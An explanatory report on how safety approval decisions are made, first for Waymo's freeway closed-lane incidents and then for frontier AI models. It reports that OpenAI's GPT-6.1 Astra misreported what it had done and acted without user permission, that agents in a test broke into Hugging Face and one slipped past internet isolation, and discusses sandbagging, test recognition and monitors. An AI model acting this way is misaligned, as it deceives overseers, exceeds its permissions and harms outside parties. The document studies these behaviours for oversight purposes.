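No one was hurt in any of the closed-lane events that Waymo reported in the autumn. The table therefore contains no mishaps if a mishap means a crash with an injury, but 24 if it means driving into a lane closed for road workers. Bishop and colleagues let the assessor choose the definition, but say that safety work would normally count potential accidents. The department did so here, which seems right because a worker standing behind the cones would have had little protection. Waymo's low injury rate isn't a reason to reject the order either, because it comes from driving on city streets.

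The order also shows that a regulator can withdraw part of an approval. Waymo can still operate on surface streets, while the Cruise suspension ended all of that company's driverless service in the state. The department will lift the freeway ban when Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has not published how much evidence would be enough.

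To show with 95% confidence that a new release enters closed lanes less than a tenth as often as the old one, Waymo would, by the rule of three, have to drive it without entering a closed lane for about 2.7 times the distance its fleet drove on freeways between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo can still test on freeways with a human at the wheel, but on a much smaller scale, so simulated and staged lane closures will probably have to supply most of the evidence. Waymo presumably had evidence of that kind for its June fix.

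*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for that problem by the end of the month, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The state's order was still in force at that point.

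### Indicators and reports

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in service to test a claim in the safety case. Accident rates are lagging indicators, because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses or entries into closed lanes, can give earlier warning.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis on its own, with a safeguard meant to disconnect its learned vision system when that system goes wrong. An indicator counts how often the safeguard fails to do this when needed, and two or fewer failures in at least ten taxi operations would validate the safeguard. This test is lenient because a safeguard that fails 30% of the time would have about a 38% chance of passing in ten attempts.

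The same paper describes a subtler problem, in which operators let the aircraft drift further off course before disconnecting the vision system, and the limit for counting failures is loosened to match. The figures would then look normal while the aircraft became less safe, so the indicator should still count failures by the original limit.

Indicators also need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. This mostly reflects how much Waymo drives. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

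Reporting duties determine which of these events reach an approver. American manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, including the events behind them and the remedy. Waymo's filing on the freeway defect shows that this is useful but can be slow. The company's field safety committee first met the day after the April events in Phoenix, but Waymo did not decide on a recall until 8 June, seven weeks later. Aviation also requires reports of severe incidents that cause no accident, and Bishop and colleagues note that its accident rates have fallen steadily over the decades it has done so. The new United Nations rules for driverless vehicles also require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting.

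Reports also have to continue after a repair. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had already received new software by then. NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026, and most of the violations it is examining happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

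### Which changes reopen an approval?

A software update can make an old safety record irrelevant, but treating every update as a new vehicle would make approval unworkable. In type-approval countries, UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to check whether an update affects an approved system and to return to the authority if it does. In California, Waymo needed permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to expand its operating area. Waymo may add to its usual release review for larger changes, such as new sensors or a new base vehicle. It separately checks whether its operations are ready for new capabilities, such as freeway driving (Favarò et al.).

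These rules determine who reviews a change, but not how much of the old evidence still counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of keeping all of it or none. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90%, so they count for only about 120 summer scenarios. Most of the old record therefore doesn't transfer, even under favourable assumptions.

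The calculation assumes the car hasn't changed, and the researchers leave software updates for future work. For updates, an assessor would have to believe the new version is at least as safe as the old one. That is plausible for a small fix, but retraining a driving model to avoid traffic cones could change how it behaves around cyclists. An approver could therefore classify updates by which claims in the safety case they might affect, rather than by how much code they change. For a retrained model, the list of possibly affected claims may be very long.

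### The public as test subjects

The main moral objection to limited starts is that they turn people who never agreed to take part into test subjects. Limiting the fleet reduces the number of people harmed, but it doesn't make each encounter safer. A pedestrian who steps out in front of the only driverless shuttle in town faces the same danger as if there were a thousand, and the first people to meet the system do so when confidence in it is lowest.

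In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner say they think no feasible amount of testing before launch will reduce doubt about whether a car is safer than human drivers to an acceptable level. They would let a developer start once it has an evidence-based expectation of meeting its safety target, and then use data from operation to strengthen that expectation. A promise to monitor the cars after launch is therefore not enough to justify starting. Koopman and Wagner also consider a robust safety culture essential, because the approach depends on the developer responding honestly to bad news.

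Another reply is that waiting also leads to deaths, as Kalra and Groves estimated, but that argument depends on the expectation that the cars will be safer. It is also weaker for freeways, where Waymo could have kept a human at the wheel for longer and still collected much of the evidence. A safety driver is the only limit that directly protects the person in front of the car, provided the driver stays alert enough to intervene.

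The objection is hardest to answer when the operator alone decides whether a failed stage can resume. Waymo's own committee responded well to the May events by restricting freeway driving within a day, but the cars were back within six weeks. Eleven more closed-lane events followed, giving road workers further cause for concern. Before each new stage, an approver could publish the kinds of event that would end it and require the operator to get outside approval before restarting. The people exposed would still not have consented, but they could check whether the operator kept to the conditions.

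## How is the call made for AI models and agents that no sector standard covers?

Sector standards start from a known use and an operational design domain, and a general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has neither. The same model may correct a pupil's essay or search a hospital's network for weaknesses, depending on who is using it. A transport authority can start a driverless shuttle on one street and watch what happens, but it is much harder to confine a general model or an agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser.

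These models and agents also lack an accident record and an agreed measure of harm. Road authorities count deaths per kilometre, but nobody knows how many computer break-ins a model has helped with, or out of how many uses. People also disagree about how to compare a stolen database with a manipulated election. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets American and European rules, covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses. It sets no tolerable frequency for such an incident, whereas the rule for airliners depends on one.

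Developers offer other evidence from testing models for dangerous abilities, asking experts to try to get round the safeguards, and monitoring use after release. A safety case can use this evidence to support one of three main arguments. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could cause it but the safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause it but would not.

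### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

In February 2025 Steve Barrett and colleagues, in a task force run by Arcadia Impact, examined how much confidence an inability argument can support. Their paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, starts from a published template for the claim that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template splits this into the claim that the model would not make attackers who use familiar methods any more dangerous, even without safeguards, and the claim that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for unknown attacks, so the second claim relies on staff noticing a new kind of attack and switching the model off in time.

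Barrett and colleagues illustrate part of the second claim with a hypothetical example. The developer claims that it can take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each of these three claims has its own evidence and a supporting assumption, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real shutdown. These make six elements, and the seventh is the assumption that no time passes between the steps.

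Barrett and colleagues then applied Assurance 2.0 and looked for defeaters. Past attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, which casts doubt on detection within a day. Managers under pressure to keep a product running might also ignore a shutdown protocol that had worked in a drill. Either doubt, if left unresolved, would have made the whole argument fail, but they went on with the calculation to see the result.

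The seven elements were each assigned an illustrative confidence of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these figures gave 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts left no confidence in it. Removing the doubt about slow detection would have raised the 17% to only 25%. To reach 95%, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of every element. The complete safety case is much larger than this fragment, so it would need even higher confidence in each element.

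### Fifty simulated experts

Some of the starting figures have to be forecasts, such as the chance that executives really would switch off a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they simulated one with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, read a summary of the group's answers and revised its estimate, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber template was to hold up. Seven of its estimates were between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the doubt that a model might scheme to evade fine-tuning, the extra training that testers can use to bring out hidden abilities.

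This method is easy to repeat, and an outsider can check every step. But fifty copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. Good calibration is also a limited test. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, and a forecaster who gave every question the same average probability could be perfectly calibrated without helping to distinguish serious doubts from minor ones.

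The most difficult obstacle was assessing the risk that monitoring would miss a new kind of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess that residual risk before accepting it. They would need to know what the attack might look like, but the template relies on monitoring because nobody knows that. Barrett and colleagues suggested putting more weight on society's or the system's ability to withstand an attack, but did not develop that argument. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the same team and budget support several of the seven elements.

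Barrett and colleagues therefore trusted such figures only for comparing arguments. They recommended that developers use methods such as Assurance 2.0 as the risks grow, and that people outside the company look for flaws in each safety case. An outside review of a missile defence system, for instance, found that the system was vulnerable to an inadvertent launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in AI safety cases, and wanted someone to write guidelines that regulators could then require.

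They also suggested studying a more modest kind of claim. A developer could claim that the probability of cyber damage above a stated sum is at most a stated percentage, instead of claiming that a model poses no unacceptable risk. The developer would then have to state how safe the model is supposed to be, and an assessor could ask how well the evidence supports that figure.

The later paper *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same method to two harder cases, a scheming coding agent and, at the extreme, a future AI far more capable than people. The ways the coding agent could do harm are easier to list and guard against. The method depends on listing doubts, and it has the least evidence to draw on for the superintelligent system, which does not exist yet and where the stakes are highest.

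### When a developer cannot rule the ability out

Barrett and colleagues thought that an inability argument might be enough for the models of early 2025. Eighteen months later, OpenAI could not make that argument about its next model. The company had set two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have the safeguards in place during development.

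In August 2026, a model called Astra did so well in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do this, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

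The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an established practice at OpenAI of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI also regards a single round of tests as showing the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. This is a cautious rule about confidence, since doubt counts against the model. It doesn't specify how small the chance must be before OpenAI can "rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, which the company leaves to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

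The framework has no equivalent rule for the next decision, whether the safeguards are good enough. It requires "appropriate safety margins" and forbids release if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but gives no figure for either. This matters more when releases are frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that a company releases a model every month and is 95% sure each time that its safeguards are adequate. If that confidence is accurate, the company will be wrong about once every 20 months, or about once every eight years if it is 99% sure. Either error rate might be acceptable for a model that can do little harm, but not for one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths.

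Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has left a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded a version of its policy for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. The company promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced to acceptable levels the risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The policy scored 10% for evidence that its assurance processes would be sufficient, because Anthropic had neither defined those processes nor explained how it would show that they worked.

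Companies can also change these thresholds. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed limits that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI said the changes tightened its practices. Even so, a company that revises a limit while a model is approaching it gives outsiders less reassurance than one that fixes its targets before each evaluation, as Waymo does.

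### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had not met OpenAI's own requirements in tests of alignment, meaning how closely it does what people want, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the original Wall Street Journal report, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

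Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that keeps stopping to ask permission is safer but also lazier. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but Jain said it "didn't quite" meet the company's bar. The Journal's report gives no scores or pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have released it with the same scores if its predecessor had been worse.

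Comparing a model with its predecessor resembles the French GAME principle for shuttles, with the practical advantage that developers can run thousands of test tasks in a day. If, hypothetically, the old model misreported its actions in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%, then running 10,000 tasks on each would produce about 100 and 200 cases, a difference too large to be due to chance. Road testers rarely have evidence that clear before approval. But the comparison only protects users from getting a worse model, and doesn't show that the old one was safe enough.

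The model must also behave in tests as it does in use. OpenAI's lowest tier for the risk of losing control includes models that can recognise a test if prompted, and may subtly underperform if instructed to. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. Clean results from such a model would be very weak evidence of safety, because the ability to evade detection both makes the model dangerous and makes its test results unreliable.

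The decision shows that OpenAI's internal threshold can stop a product shortly before launch, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers liked. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one, so safety and commercial interest largely favored the same decision.

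### Harm before release

A release threshold doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved models that OpenAI never planned to release. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count is the beginning of an accident record, but nobody has published the number of agent runs or hours needed to calculate a rate.

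OpenAI has since moved part of the decision earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

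By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training, when staff know least about a model's alignment, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring. They train frontier models without live internet access and test the isolation by having their strongest models try to break out. This reduces how much depends on the model, the component OpenAI trusts least, as was done with the software at Sizewell B.

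This only works if the isolation is better understood than the model, and the record so far is mixed. In September an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system, which is the second layer of protection, flagged it within 15 minutes. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the model stops writing down its plans, so OpenAI also tests how easily its monitors can detect bad behaviour.

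In November OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. Another, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro describes extensive access and plans for public reports, but mentions no power for the evaluators to stop a release. Their findings will give outsiders a better basis for judging the company's confidence than its own summaries do.

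### Duties to publish, and duties to pass

Laws and voluntary commitments now require more of developers, but mostly documents and checks. The table is based on reports by The Paypers on New York and California, the law firm Morrison Foerster on Illinois, and Reuters on the White House accord. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have joined the accord.

| Rule | What developers must do | Required outside check |
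|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord, voluntary | Form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors hired by the same date |

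None of these rules sets a maximum level of risk for a model or a minimum level of confidence that its developer must reach. Minimum standards for internal controls under the White House accord are due by 31 January 2027. They may set a pass mark for how a company manages safety, much as European authorities audit a carmaker's safety management system before they assess the car. A company could meet such standards and still choose a lax threshold for its models.

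The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more reasoning about each model from the companies that choose to sign it. Under the framework OpenAI wrote to meet both the code and Californian law, it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must revise its report on the model if the justification weakens, and it decides every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. An approver of driverless shuttles would consider this good practice, but here the developer both defines "acceptable" and judges whether the model meets that definition.

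*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "AI Assurance Levels", which would grade the auditor's confidence separately from the quality of the company's safety work. An auditor could then report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and the right level of assurance depends partly on the cost of the audit and the consequences of a mistake. Like the grades of assurance in SORA, the drone scheme, these levels would let a law state how much checking it requires, but they would not set how safe the model has to be.

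The companies have asked for common standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's hope for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for technical safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Until that body publishes a standard, two developers can reach opposite decisions from similar test results and both comply with every rule in the table.

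### Robots run by general models

Robotics has safety standards, but they leave a gap when a general model controls part of the robot. An engineer can give a robot arm's emergency stop a safety integrity level under IEC 61508 and test it against a target failure rate. No such target exists for the general model that interprets the instruction "clear the table" and decides to carry a pan of hot oil past a child. The arm may move slowly, apply little force and meet every requirement for its safety functions while carrying the oil.

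*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such robots, explains why checking each part separately is not enough. Whether a movement is safe depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby, so a guard that monitors only speed and position cannot always detect danger. Reliable controls may also carry out an unsafe plan correctly. Stopping the robot, the usual fallback, can be dangerous if it is balancing on two legs, supporting a load or holding on to a person.

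The survey proposes six levels of trustworthiness for robots, from T0, where nobody has substantiated any claim, to T5, where the robot stays trustworthy while its operators manage changes to it. It doesn't assume a universal performance threshold or a common level of acceptable risk. Each level applies to a particular robot, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence. The levels are suggestions and carry no certification, but under them a supplier couldn't use a good record in a warehouse to justify putting the same model in a care home.

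For now, an approver can make the most progress by narrowing the robot's job. A robot that moves closed boxes inside a fenced area has a fixed use and a definable environment, and conventional guards can stop it if someone enters. The general model controlling it matters less because the guards protect people whatever the model does. A care-home robot has to touch people to be useful, so the approver has to rely on the model to act safely and needs evidence that it will, which no machine standard specifies.
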